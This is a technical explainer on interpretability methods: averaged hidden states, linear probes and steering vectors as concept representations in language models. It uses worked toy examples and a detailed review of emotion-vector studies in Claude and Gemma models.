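# Averaged hidden states, linear probes and steering vectors as representations of concepts in language models

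## What does it mean for a language model to represent a concept as a vector?

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. It represents each piece as a vector, which is a list of numbers, and changes these vectors step by step to produce its prediction. Interpretability researchers study the vectors to find out what information about a text they contain, such as whether a statement is true or a story is frightening. Researchers widely use three methods to find a concept in the vectors. They can average the vectors over many texts that express the concept, train a simple classifier to detect the concept from the vectors, or look for a vector that changes what the model writes when it is added to the model's own vectors. Each method produces one vector for the concept, and these vectors often differ even when they come from the same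 data.

### From a sentence to hidden states

*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) uses the prompt "I hate you because". A language model first splits this prompt into four tokens, one per word, though a token can also be a fragment of a word. It then looks up a starting vector for each token, called an embedding. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and their length (how many numbers each contains) stays the same throughout. GPT-2-XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, uses vectors of 1,600 numbers. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and uses vectors of 4,096 numbers.

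Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information from earlier tokens to the current one, and a feed-forward network then transforms each token's vector on its own. Neither part overwrites the vector; each computes an output and adds it. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Single Concept Vector*, write the step as

new *h* = *h* + *a* + *m*

where *h* is the vector that enters the layer, *a* is the output of attention, and *m* is what the feed-forward network computes from *h* + *a*. With two numbers in place of thousands: if the vector at "because" is (1, 0), attention adds (0.5, 2) and the feed-forward network adds (−0.5, 1), then the layer ends with (1, 3).

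*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream. After each layer, it is the sum of the embedding and everything the layers have added so far. What one layer adds stays unless a later layer cancels it. A hidden state is the value of the residual stream at one token position after one layer, so a four-token input to a 32-layer model produces 128 hidden states.

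It matters which of the 128 vectors a researcher picks. The embedding of "because" contains no information about hatred, so the fourth position can get that information only through attention. In these models, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so only the last one has access to the whole prompt. The model computes its next token from the final hidden state there. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) describes a probe that reads the hidden state at the same position but at an earlier layer. Zhao and colleagues use the last token's hidden state to represent the entire text, while other researchers average over many tokens.

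A single number in a hidden state need not mean anything by itself. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole residual stream, along with the matrices that interact with it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. This is one reason to look for concepts in directions, which can combine all the numbers in the hidden state.

### Scores, spread and AUROC

To illustrate the arithmetic, suppose hidden states have only two numbers, two frightening texts give (4, 1) and (6, 3), and two calm texts give (1, 2) and (3, 4).

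A direction is a vector of length 1, such as (0.6, 0.8). The dot product of two vectors multiplies their matching numbers and adds up the results. A hidden state's dot product with the direction is its score, which measures how far it extends along the direction. The hidden state (6, 3) scores 0.6 × 6 + 0.8 × 3 = 6.0. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the lengths of both vectors, so it depends only on the angle between them. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at a right angle and −1 for opposite ones. The two measures can rank hidden states differently. For example, the calm text at (3, 4) scores only 5.0, but its cosine similarity with the direction is 1, against 0.89 for (6, 3).

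Variance measures spread as the average squared difference from the mean. The frightening texts have first numbers 4 and 6, with a mean of 5 and a variance of 1. Covariance measures whether two quantities rise and fall together. It is calculated by multiplying each text's differences from the two means, then averaging the products over the texts. The second numbers, 1 and 3, rise with the first, and the covariance is 1. A covariance matrix contains the covariance for every pair of positions in the vector. For a model with 4,096 numbers per hidden state, it has almost 17 million entries.

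The usual measure of a detector is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a random text with the concept scores above a random text without it, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The frightening texts score 3.2 and 6.0 along (0.6, 0.8), and the calm texts score 2.2 and 5.0. The frightening text scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75, which makes (0.6, 0.8) a mediocre detector of fear.

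### The linear representation hypothesis

Looking for a better direction for a concept assumes that one exists. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis in Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch describe the linear representation hypothesis as the idea that a model represents high-level concepts as directions in its vector space. They connect the hypothesis to measurement and control. If fear has a direction, a researcher should be able to measure how much fear a text contains by taking the dot product of a hidden state with that direction, and to make the output more fearful by shifting hidden states along it.

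Their formal version starts from pairs of words that differ in a single concept, such as "king" and "queen" for gender. It defines the concept once in the space of output words, which corresponds to probing, and once in the space of contexts, which corresponds to steering. The central result, as *From Weights to Activations* (2026) summarises it, is that a "causal inner product" unifies the two definitions. This is a modified dot product under which concepts that can vary independently, such as gender and language, lie at right angles, which the ordinary dot product does not guarantee. The theory covers only the last layer, as Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) stress in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, whereas in most experiments reading and steering work best in the middle layers.

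Lee and colleagues counted 11 new papers that used the phrase in 2023 and 447 in 2025. The strong form of the hypothesis, that models represent *all* features as single directions, is false. For example, some models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and no single line can place Sunday next to both Saturday and Monday while keeping the rest in order. The weak form, that *some* features are directions, has plenty of support, including for sentiment, grammatical number and the latitude and longitude of places. But it is nearly impossible to refute, because its defenders can treat any counterexample as an exception.

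The survey recommends stating the hypothesis for one feature in one model, at one layer and on one data set. A model trained on records of the board game Othello shows why the exact feature matters. Linear probes trained to distinguish black pieces from white ones using the model's hidden states reached 62–75% accuracy. When researchers relabelled the same pieces as "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player to move, accuracy rose to 99%. The hidden states already contained the board position, but the first set of labels did not match how the model represented it.

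*From Weights to Activations* argues that successful steering requires only a place in the model where adding a vector has a predictable effect, and approximate linearity can be enough for that.

### Three vectors for one concept

Computing an averaged hidden state requires only texts that express the concept. The researcher runs the model on these texts and averages the hidden states. The result, called the concept mean, has as many numbers as a single hidden state. For fear in the toy data, it is (5, 2). *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) notes that the hidden states of random tokens tend to point in the same direction, so much of a concept mean has little to do with the concept. Researchers therefore usually subtract a baseline. This can be an average over many concepts, which gives a centred mean, or the average over texts without the concept,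 which gives the mean difference. The mean difference requires a second set of texts, and for fear it is (5, 2) − (2, 3) = (3, −1).

A linear probe is a classifier that takes hidden states as input and is trained on labelled examples with and without the concept. Training searches for a weight vector *w* and a constant *b* that make *w*·*h* + *b* high for examples with the concept and low for those without it. Logistic regression, the usual choice, turns this number into a probability with the formula 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*h* + *b*)). In the toy data, the weights (1, −1) with *b* = −1 separate the groups with the widest possible gap. Both frightening texts get a probability of 0.88 and both calm ones get 0.12. The learned weight vector depends on the training sample. Zhao and colleagues generated 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative descriptions for each of their concepts and trained 1,000 probes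 per concept on random subsets. They then represented each concept as a cloud of vectors instead of a single vector, which they considered unstable.

A steering vector is any vector that a researcher adds to hidden states while the model runs to change its output. It is defined by how it is used, so it can come from any source, and researchers often use a mean difference. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Nguyen and Leng, 2025) sorts the sources into four groups: differences between hidden states on contrasting prompts, probe weights, unsupervised methods such as principal component analysis (which finds the directions of greatest variance), and vectors that a training procedure optimises for the desired output. The data required ranges from one pair of prompts to a large labelled set. The researcher also chooses a layer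 and a strength, then judges the vector by the text the model produces.

### Where the methods came from

Arithmetic on word meanings predates today's language models. In *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013) represented each word by one fixed vector, whatever its context. Taking the vector for "King", subtracting "Man" and adding "Woman" gives a point whose nearest neighbour is "Queen". Their procedure measures nearness by cosine similarity and excludes the three input words from the search. The arithmetic is less reliable than this example suggests. Lee and colleagues cite a later set of word vectors, GloVe, that solved 75% of such analogies on one test and under 30% on a larger one.

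Probes came from research on image classifiers. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, trained a separate linear classifier on the output of each layer and compared these probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network. The probes measure the model without influencing it. In ResNet-50, a standard image network, the probes' error fell almost steadily with depth, from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 near the end. Later layers cannot contain more information about the image than the image itself, so the error falls because the network gradually puts that information into a form that a linear classifier can use.

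Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, studied the probe's weights themselves. To find a vector for "striped", they trained a linear classifier to tell images of striped things from random images, then took the vector at right angles to its boundary, which they called a concept activation vector. They then calculated how much the network's score for "zebra" would change if its internal state shifted slightly along this vector, so their method combined reading and intervening. They also warned that a random set of images yields a vector too, a problem that applies to all the later work. To guard against it, they repeated the training, typically 500 times with different random images, and kept only concepts whose effect on the score was consistent.

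Turner and colleagues used vectors to control the text a model generates. Their method, activation addition, requires no training. It runs the model on "Love" and on "Hate", subtracts one set of hidden states from the other, scales the difference and adds it while the model processes a new prompt. Given the prompt "I hate you because", the unmodified model wrote "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen", while the model with the vector added wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". A similar vector for weddings, added at the best layer of GPT-2-XL, raised the share of outputs containing wedding-related words from about 2% to more than 90%.

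Recent work often uses one vector both to measure a concept and to change the model's behaviour. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) computed centred means for 171 emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and tested them on the model's choices between pairs of activities. The more strongly an activity's hidden states aligned with the "blissful" vector, the more the model tended to prefer that activity (a correlation of 0.71). Adding the same vector at the tokens that described an activity raised its preference rating by an average of 212 points on the Elo scale, which is also used to rate chess players. Adding the "hostile" vector lowered ratings by 303 points.

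### When the vectors disagree

A vector that serves both purposes may not be the best one for either. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that a mean difference and a set of probe weights are different kinds of object, even though a computer stores both as lists of numbers. A mean difference is a displacement from one average hidden state to another, while probe weights are a rule for turning a hidden state into a score. A change of units therefore affects them differently. For example, doubling the first number of every hidden state in the toy data would change the mean difference from (3, −1) to (6, −1), but the probe weights would have to change from (1, −1) to (0.5, −1) to keep the same scores.

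In the original units, both vectors separate the frightening texts from the calm ones perfectly (an AUROC of 1), but they point in different directions. The probe's weights cancel the variation that the two numbers share within each group. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) treats this adjustment for covariance as the standard result for logistic regression when both groups follow normal distributions with the same covariance. The two vectors also have different effects when used for steering. Adding (3, −1) to the calm texts' numbers gives exactly the numbers of the two frightening texts. Adding (2, −2), twice the probe's weights, raises the probe's output for the calm texts to 0.88, but it moves their average only to (4, 1), short of the frightening average of (5, 2).

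Real hidden states have thousands of numbers, and nobody knows in advance which differences between two sets of texts are due to the concept. When an averaged hidden state, a probe and a steering vector for the same concept point in different directions, what can a researcher conclude from each?

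## How is a concept vector made by averaging hidden states?

Averaging involves no training, but the researcher has to decide which texts to use, which layer and token positions to read, and what to subtract from the result. These decisions can change the vector so much that two averages for the same emotion in the same model lie almost at a right angle to each other.

### The emotion recipe, step by step

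Sofroniew and colleagues computed their emotion vectors for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in six steps:

1. They listed 171 emotion words and 100 topics, such as "A neighbor wants to install a fence". For each combination of emotion and topic, they had the model write 12 stories of about a paragraph. This gave 1,200 stories per emotion and 205,200 in total.
2. They ran the model on every story and recorded the hidden states. Most of their results use a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.
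3. Within each story, they averaged the hidden states from the 50th token onward, since the emotion should be apparent by then.
4. They averaged the results over all the stories for an emotion, which gives its concept mean.
5. From each concept mean, they subtracted the average of all 171, which gives a centred mean.
6. From each centred mean, they removed the directions along which hidden states vary most on emotionally neutral text.

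Averaging within each story first gives every story equal weight. If the researchers had pooled all the tokens, a story with 150 tokens after the cutoff would have counted three times as much as one with 50.

The model was instructed to convey the emotion in each story through actions, physical sensations, dialogue and setting, and never to use the emotion word or a direct synonym. Otherwise the hidden states at the word "afraid" would have entered the average, and the vector might have represented mainly the word. The stories for every emotion also cover the same 100 topics. If the frightening stories had been about burglaries and the joyful ones about weddings, the vectors would partly represent those topics. Because the topics are shared, any effect the fence topic has on the hidden states regardless of emotion is equal in all 171 concept means, and step 5 removes it.

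*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) repeated the procedure on Gemma 2 27B, a Google model whose weights anyone can download. The original stories were not public, so Hollowell had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write another 205,200 with the same instructions. In a check of 300 stories, 298 clearly depicted the intended emotion and none used the emotion word. Hollowell also had to choose details that the published method left out, including the neutral texts and how to apply step 6 at different layers. Because Claude wrote the stories, the vectors describe how Gemma represents emotion as Claude writes it, which may differ from emotion in human writing.

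### Recipes with fewer texts

Lindsey (2025) used a much shorter method in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, a study of whether Claude models can notice vectors that a researcher adds to their hidden states. To get a vector for "bread", Lindsey gave the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and took the hidden state at the last token before the model's reply. Lindsey then subtracted the average hidden state for the same prompt with 100 other words in place of "bread", such as "gondolas", "laughter" and "knowledge". In tests, adding the vector with enough strength made the model's responses reflect the word.

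In *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026) shortened the prompt further, to the word alone, and averaged over the word's tokens. In *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used more text but controlled it more tightly. They instructed Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, to respond to each of 480 short descriptions of events with anger, sadness, happiness, fear, surprise and disgust in turn. For each event, they then subtracted the average hidden state over the six emotions.

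| Recipe | Texts per concept | Token positions | Average subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sofroniew and colleagues | 1,200 stories | 50th token onward | All 171 emotions |
| Wang and colleagues | Up to 480 events | Last token of the prompt | Six emotions, same event |
| Lindsey | One prompt | Last token before the reply | 100 other words |
| Wybitul and colleagues | One word | The word's own tokens | 100 other words |

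Subtracting each event's average gives the same vectors as subtracting one overall average at the end if every emotion appears with every event, because the average of the event averages is then the overall average. The two procedures differ only when some combinations are missing, for example because the researchers dropped a response in which the model didn't express the emotion.

### Which tokens to average

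The last token before a reply is a sensible place to look for what the model is about to write. Sofroniew and colleagues tested this with eight prompts in which the user's emotion differed from the one they expected in the reply. Emotion scores at the last token before the reply had a correlation of 0.87 with scores during the reply, compared with 0.59 for scores at the end of the user's message. This complicates the one-prompt recipe, because a hidden state from this position may represent being about to talk about bread as well as bread itself.

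In the first few layers, the last token is a poor place to read the hidden state, because attention has not yet moved much information there from the rest of the prompt. Wybitul and colleagues wanted to compare text with images as early as layer 1, so they read the hidden states at the word itself.

In later layers, the best place to look for a concept is sometimes a token other than the word for it. Hollowell used emotion vectors to score the tokens in ordinary documents. When a document contained the emotion word, that word had the highest score only 6.1% of the time. Averaging over a whole passage avoids having to guess where the relevant hidden states are, but it mixes them with many others. In the original stories, the emotion vectors still gave the highest scores where a character expressed an emotion or the reader could infer one, even though the average weighted every token after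 the 50th equally.

Token positions can also determine which concept the average represents. Sofroniew and colleagues generated dialogues between a human and an AI assistant and assigned each speaker an emotion independently. They then averaged hidden states from the assistant's turns, grouped either by the assistant's emotion or by the human's. The two resulting vectors for the same emotion were nearly at a right angle. However, the vector for the assistant's emotion during its own turns closely matched the vector for the human's emotion during the human's turns. The model therefore seems to represent the current speaker's emotion separately from the other participant's, so a researcher who wants a fear vector has to choose between the two.

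### Why the raw average is a poor stand-in for the concept

Suppose that the concept mean for concept *i* is

*c*ᵢ = *m* + *a*ᵢ

where *m* is common to all texts and *a*ᵢ is specific to the concept. Let *m* have length 10, let each *a*ᵢ have length 1, and let all of them be at right angles to one another. The dot product of two concept means is then *m*·*m* = 100, since every other product is zero. Each concept mean has a squared length of 100 + 1 = 101. The cosine similarity between any two concepts is therefore 100/101, or 0.99. Fear and bread would look almost identical, although they have nothing in common except what they share with every other text.

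Wybitul and colleagues note that the shared component also dominates the cosines between real hidden states unless it is subtracted. Wang and colleagues found that in the early layers of Llama-3.2-3B, hidden states for the same event overlapped in a plot whatever the emotion, and distinct clusters appeared only from layer 9. After they subtracted each event's average, a linear probe separated the six emotions perfectly at the first layer. The event descriptions were the same for all six emotions, so the first layer's attention had probably already copied a trace of the instruction to the last token. The trace was too small to see next to what the hidden states had in common.

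The raw average also makes a bad detector. In the example, a fear text at *m* + *a*₁ has a dot product of 101 with the concept mean for fear, and a bread text at *m* + *a*₂ has a dot product of 100. If another bread text extends 2% further along *m*, its dot product is 102, higher than the fear text's. Steering with the raw average would mostly add more of *m*.

Centring removes *m*. The average over *K* concepts is *m* + *ā*, where *ā* is the average of the concept-specific parts, so subtracting it leaves *a*ᵢ − *ā*. The dot product of two such vectors is −1/*K*, and each has a squared length of (*K* − 1)/*K*. Dividing one by the other gives

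cosine = −1/(*K* − 1)

For 171 unrelated concepts, the cosine similarity between two centred means is −0.006, so they are nearly at right angles, as the original *a*ᵢ are. For six concepts it is −0.2, so a centred set of six emotions will show moderately negative similarities even if the emotions are unrelated in the model. For two it is −1, because two centred means always point in exactly opposite directions, whatever the concepts are.

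The one-prompt recipe gives a slightly different result because its baseline words are separate from the concepts under study. With 100 baseline words and the same assumptions, the cosine between two unrelated concepts is +1/101, because subtracting the same baseline average from both vectors leaves them with a small shared component.

### The baseline is a contrast class

A centred mean looks like a different kind of vector from a mean difference, but a line of algebra shows that they have the same direction. The overall average includes the concept itself with weight 1/*K*, so

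*c*ᵢ − (average of all *K*) = ((*K* − 1)/*K*) × (*c*ᵢ − average of the other *K* − 1)

With 171 emotions, the factor is 170/171, which shortens the vector by 0.6% without changing its direction. A centred mean is therefore a mean difference that uses the other concepts as the examples without the concept.

The "afraid" vector therefore represents how stories about fear differ from stories about 170 other emotions, not how they differ from unemotional text. The subtraction removes anything that all emotional stories share, perhaps including the fact that a character feels something strongly. It also removes a little of fear itself, because the other emotions include "scared", "frightened" and "terrified".

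The contrast class may not be the one the researcher intended. For *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026), Henry computed mean differences for 17 concepts from about 250 pairs of passages each. The second passage in each pair was supposed to lack the concept, but human raters found that this failed for some concepts. For "moral valence", none of the ten pairs they checked passed, because the second passages were morally bad instead of morally neutral. The resulting direction therefore runs from bad to good, not from morally neutral to morally charged. Henry points out that automated tests cannot detect this, because a direction can separate opposites as well as it separates presence from absence.

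When the two sides of the comparison are opposites, the negative of the vector also has a clear meaning. For example, reversing a vector that points from bad to good gives one that points from good to bad. Lindsey notes that the negative of a one-prompt vector like "bread" has no obvious meaning, since the other side of the comparison is an average of many unrelated words.

Subtracting a baseline removes only what all the concepts share to the same degree. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) applied the one-prompt recipe to 500 concepts in Gemma 3 27B. The direction along which the vectors varied most accounted for 18.4% of their variance, compared with about 0.2% if the vectors had all been at right angles to one another. One end of this direction favoured output tokens such as "facts" and "knowledge", and the other favoured "confused" and "ambiguous", so the direction may represent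 something like the model's confidence. If so, a word that the model has a lot of information about would have more of this component than the baseline average, and the excess would remain in the word's vector.

### What averaging removes and what it keeps

Names, places, phrasing and other details specific to each story shift its hidden states away from the concept mean in different directions. Averaging over many stories largely cancels these shifts. If a single story is typically a distance σ from the true mean, the average of *n* independent stories is off by about σ/√*n*, so halving the error takes four times as many stories.

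Suppose again that each concept-specific part has length 1, and that σ is 20. With 100 stories, the error is about 2, twice the length of the concept-specific part. With 1,200 it is 0.58, and with 10,000 it is 0.2. In a space of thousands of dimensions, a random error is almost always nearly perpendicular to the concept's direction, so the cosine between the estimated and true directions is about 1/√(1 + error²). That is 0.45 with 100 stories, 0.87 with 1,200 and 0.98 with 10,000. Adding more stories reduces the error more than using longer ones, because tokens in the same story share its details.

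Researchers can measure this sampling error by splitting the data in half, computing the direction from each half and comparing the two. Henry compared mean differences in seven models this way and found an average cosine of 0.970. If the errors in the two halves are independent, a direction based on all 250 pairs should have a cosine of about 0.99 with the direction from unlimited data. In an eighth model, Gemma 2 2B, the cosine between halves was only 0.760, which implies a cosine of about 0.93 for the direction based on all the pairs. A few hundred examples can therefore be enough to make sampling error small, but this is worth checking for each model.

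Averaging keeps whatever the texts for a concept have in common, however many texts are used. If most of the frightening stories take place at night, the average will contain night as reliably as fear, and adding more stories of the same kind will only estimate that mixture more precisely. The one-prompt recipe, by contrast, cancels the wording "Tell me about", which the baseline shares, but it can't average out anything peculiar to the concept's word, such as how common that word is, because it uses only one prompt per concept.

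Vocabulary is an especially hard confound to exclude. Hollowell also averaged the tokens' embeddings instead of their hidden states, so that the averages reflect only which tokens the stories use and how often. The resulting vectors for "afraid" and "scared" had a cosine similarity of 0.96, compared with 0.99 for the vectors made from hidden states at layer 31. The ban on emotion words keeps "afraid" out of the stories, but they can still convey fear by mentioning trembling hands and held breath. High similarity between two emotion vectors is therefore weak evidence that the model has inferred what a character feels.

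### Removing what varies in neutral text

Sofroniew and colleagues noticed that confounds unrelated to emotion sometimes influenced the scores along their vectors, and they used step 6 of the recipe to address this. They ran the model on neutral dialogues in which an AI assistant answers questions or helps with tasks, including programming. They then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which the hidden states varied most, and kept enough of them to explain 50% of the variance. Since these texts express no emotion, variation along these directions presumably reflects other things, such as subject matter or format.

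To remove a direction *u* from a vector *v*, a researcher subtracts the part of *v* that lies along it:

new *v* = *v* − (*v*·*u*)*u*

In the toy data, the mean difference for fear was (3, −1). Suppose neutral texts vary mostly along (0.6, 0.8). The dot product of the two vectors is 1.8 − 0.8 = 1, so subtracting 1 × (0.6, 0.8) from the mean difference leaves (2.4, −1.8). This new vector is at a right angle to (0.6, 0.8), so moving a text along (0.6, 0.8) no longer changes its fear score. Principal components are at right angles to one another, so the researcher can remove them one at a time.

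This step had a modest effect on the emotion vectors. Sofroniew and colleagues report that it made the scores fluctuate less from one token to the next, and that their qualitative findings also hold without it. In Gemma, where Hollowell used 500 neutral dialogues, it removed 18% of the variance in the vectors. The correlation between the vectors' main axis and human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is rose from 0.68 to 0.72.

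The method cannot remove a confound that hardly varies in the neutral texts. For example, if none of the dialogues mentions the time of day, "night" stays in the fear vector. The method also removes any part of the concept that lies along a direction in which the neutral texts vary. Raising the threshold above 50% would remove more of the confounds but also more of the concept. Sofroniew and colleagues expect that some confounds from the stories remain.

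### Which layer to use

The emotion researchers chose a layer two-thirds of the way through the model partly because early-layer vectors respond to emotional words, while later ones also reflect what the text means. In one test, a user reports feeling great after taking either 1,000 mg or a dangerous 8,000 mg of the painkiller Tylenol, and asks for more. The score for "terrified" showed no clear difference between the two prompts in early layers, but in later layers it was higher for the dangerous dose, especially just before the reply. When the text said "not feeling" an emotion instead of "feeling" it, the score at the emotion word was similar in early layers and fell to near zero only in late ones.

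Another approach is to try many layers and keep the one that works best, but the best layer depends on the task. Lindsey found that Claude Opus 4.1 was best at detecting an added vector when it was added about two-thirds of the way through the model's layers. In a different test, Lindsey inserted a word into the model's response and asked whether it had meant to say it. Adding the vector for that word beforehand made the model more likely to say yes. This worked best at a layer slightly past the halfway point, and the two-thirds layer was not effective.

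A researcher can also choose a layer without running the task, by measuring how well it separates texts with and without the concept. *The Concept Allocation Zone* (2026), also by Henry, uses the score

*S* = (distance between the two means) / √(average total variance within the two groups)

where total variance is the sum of the variances of all the numbers in the hidden state. In the toy data, the means are √10 apart and each group has a total variance of 2, so *S* = √10/√2 = 2.24. The usual practice is to compute something like this at every layer and take the vector from the peak. The score is only a rough guide to how well a linear classifier could do, since it counts variance in every direction, including directions that have no bearing on the concept.

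A concept often peaks at more than one depth. Across 35 models and seven concepts, Henry found an average of 2.2 regions of depth per concept and model, each around a separate peak. In Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, the concept of temporal order peaked at 17% and 50% of the model's depth. A search for the single best layer would have found only the second peak.

The direction also changes. Across 493 combinations of model and concept, Henry found an average cosine of 0.285 between the mean differences at the start and end of each region. Two halves of the data gave a cosine of 0.970, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the change, although Henry measured the 0.970 at the peak, where the estimate is least noisy. The 0.285 also depends on where the regions begin and end, since the direction has more room to change in a wider region.

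Henry proposed waiting until the direction has settled. To compare directions, Henry removed each one from the hidden states and measured how well the final layer still separated the two groups. Directions from the end of each region reduced the separation more than directions from the peak in 341 of the 493 cases, or 69%. Compared with directions from other layers at a similar depth, however, they reduced it more only 53% of the time, no better than chance. The advantage came from using later layers rather than from waiting for the direction to settle. Some of it may come from the test itself, because removing a direction late leaves the model fewer layers in which to restore the distinction.

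These changes in direction are compatible with Hollowell's finding that the emotion vectors in Gemma are very stable between layers 27 and 34, because Hollowell compared the pattern of similarities among the 171 vectors at one layer with the pattern at another. That pattern would stay the same if all the vectors rotated together, even though each vector would change. The same emotions would therefore be close together at layers 27 and 34, but a vector from one layer might not work at the other. Lindsey avoided this problem by computing each vector at the layer where the experiment would add it.

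## What do averaged vectors show about how concepts relate to one another?

Centred means for many concepts share one baseline, so researchers can compare any two concepts. For emotions, these comparisons produce a map that resembles psychologists' map based on human ratings. Much of the map is already present in the vocabulary of the stories used to compute the means, and parts of it change with the choice of texts, layer and emotions.

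### From vectors to a map

The simplest way to compare averaged vectors is to compute the cosine for each pair. If the centred means are joy (3, 1), serenity (3, −1), terror (−3, 1) and gloom (−3, −1), joy has a cosine of 0.8 with serenity, −0.8 with terror and −1 with gloom. A set of 171 emotions has 14,535 such pairs.

K-means clustering sorts the vectors into *k* groups, a number the researcher chooses. It picks *k* starting centres at random, assigns each vector to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats until the groups stop changing. With *k* = 2, it will usually put joy with serenity and terror with gloom. An unlucky start can leave joy grouped with terror, so researchers try several starts and keep the grouping whose vectors lie closest to their centres.

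Principal component analysis finds the directions along which the vectors vary and ranks them by the share of the variance each explains. Here the first numbers have a variance of 9 and the second numbers a variance of 1, so the first component explains 90% of the variance and the second explains 10%. The components have no labels, so researchers have to interpret them. The first seems to separate pleasant emotions from unpleasant ones, and the second seems to separate intense emotions from quiet ones. Researchers check such an interpretation by correlating the emotions' positions along a component with people's ratings of how pleasant or intense the emotions are.

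The share of variance that a principal component explains is hard to interpret without a baseline. If the centred means of 171 concepts were equally long and unrelated apart from the effect of centring, each of their 170 components would explain about 0.6% of the variance. With six concepts, each of the five components would explain 20%.

### The map of 171 emotions

In Claude Sonnet 4.5, Sofroniew and colleagues found high cosine similarity between the vectors for fear and anxiety, joy and excitement, and sadness and grief. Pairs such as joy and sadness had negative cosine similarity. Clustering the vectors with *k* = 10 put joy, excitement and elation in one cluster; sadness, grief and melancholy in another; and anger, hostility and frustration in a third.

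The first component explained 26% of the variance and ran from fear and panic to joy and optimism. The second explained 15% and separated serene, reflective states from angry or playful ones. Psychologists call these two dimensions valence (how pleasant an emotion is) and arousal (how intense it is). For the 45 emotions also included in a set of human ratings from 1977, the first component correlated with valence at 0.81 and the second with arousal at 0.66. At some layers, arousal was spread over the second and third components.

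A plot of the first two components leaves out 59% of the variance, so emotions that look close together on it may be far apart in the full space. Sofroniew and colleagues treated this map as a sanity check on their vectors. They did not find it surprising, and expected that a simple embedding model might produce something similar from the same stories.

### Replications in open models

Hollowell used the base version of Gemma 2 27B, which Google trained to predict text but not to act as an assistant. At a layer chosen in advance, the first two components explained 26.7% and 13.4% of the variance. The first had a correlation of 0.72 with valence, and the second had a correlation of 0.67 with arousal. These correlations are imprecise because only 45 emotions have ratings. The 95% confidence interval for the valence correlation runs from 0.54 to 0.85, which includes Claude's 0.81.

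Gemma's and Claude's clusters were also similar. Hollowell ran k-means with 50 random seeds and compared the groupings using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The index averaged 0.69 between two runs on Gemma and was 0.66 between Gemma's clusters and Claude's, so the two models differed only slightly more than two runs on the same model. Joy, anger and fear formed stable groups, while "infatuated" and "bored" often moved between groups.

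Hollowell does not count arousal as replicated, because its match with the second component was unstable before layer 27 and depended on the list of emotions. When Hollowell recomputed the components for random sets of 27 emotions, the median correlation fell to 0.43. This may explain why *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026), which also used 27 emotions, found arousal spread over several components, while the first component alone tracked valence (a correlation of up to 0.89). A regression that combined the components reached 0.87 for arousal, so the vectors can contain information about arousal even when no single component tracks it.

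*Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it matters which model writes the stories. Two small models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, wrote nine stories for each of the 171 emotions, and each model then read both sets. Valence replicated with either set, but arousal was much clearer in Gemma's stories, even when Apertus read them. Van der Ben and colleagues suggest that Gemma's stories vary more in intensity and physical reactions, but they have not tested this.

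| Study | Model | Stories | Valence, first component | Arousal, second component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sofroniew and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude's | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Hollowell | Gemma 2 27B | Claude's | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| van der Ben and colleagues | Apertus-8B | Apertus's | 0.72 | 0.21 |
| van der Ben and colleagues | Apertus-8B | Gemma's | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| van der Ben and colleagues | Gemma-4-E4B | Apertus's | 0.79 | 0.20 |
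| van der Ben and colleagues | Gemma-4-E4B | Gemma's | 0.83 | 0.43 |

The last four rows give the best result from any layer, which makes them look stronger than results from a layer chosen in advance. With Gemma-4-E4B and its own stories, the correlation between the first component and valence fell from 0.83 at layer 16 to 0.14 at layer 17, and was 0.10 at layer 28, two-thirds of the way through the model. A researcher who looked only at layer 28 would have concluded that the first component was unrelated to valence. The overall arrangement of the emotions changed much less, and van der Ben and colleagues conclude that the valence information was still there. Principal component analysis ranks directions by variance, so valence can stop being the first component if some other difference between the stories grows larger.

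The map does not seem to depend on removing the directions along which neutral text varies. In Gemma 2 27B, removing them raised the correlation for arousal only from 0.62 to 0.67, and the correlation for valence by a similarly small amount. Van der Ben and colleagues removed these directions in every analysis, so their results do not show whether removing them matters.

### Does the map come from the stories?

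Stories about similar emotions share vocabulary, which can make the emotions' vectors similar even if the model has inferred nothing about the characters. Hollowell's replication cannot rule this out by itself, because Claude wrote its stories too.

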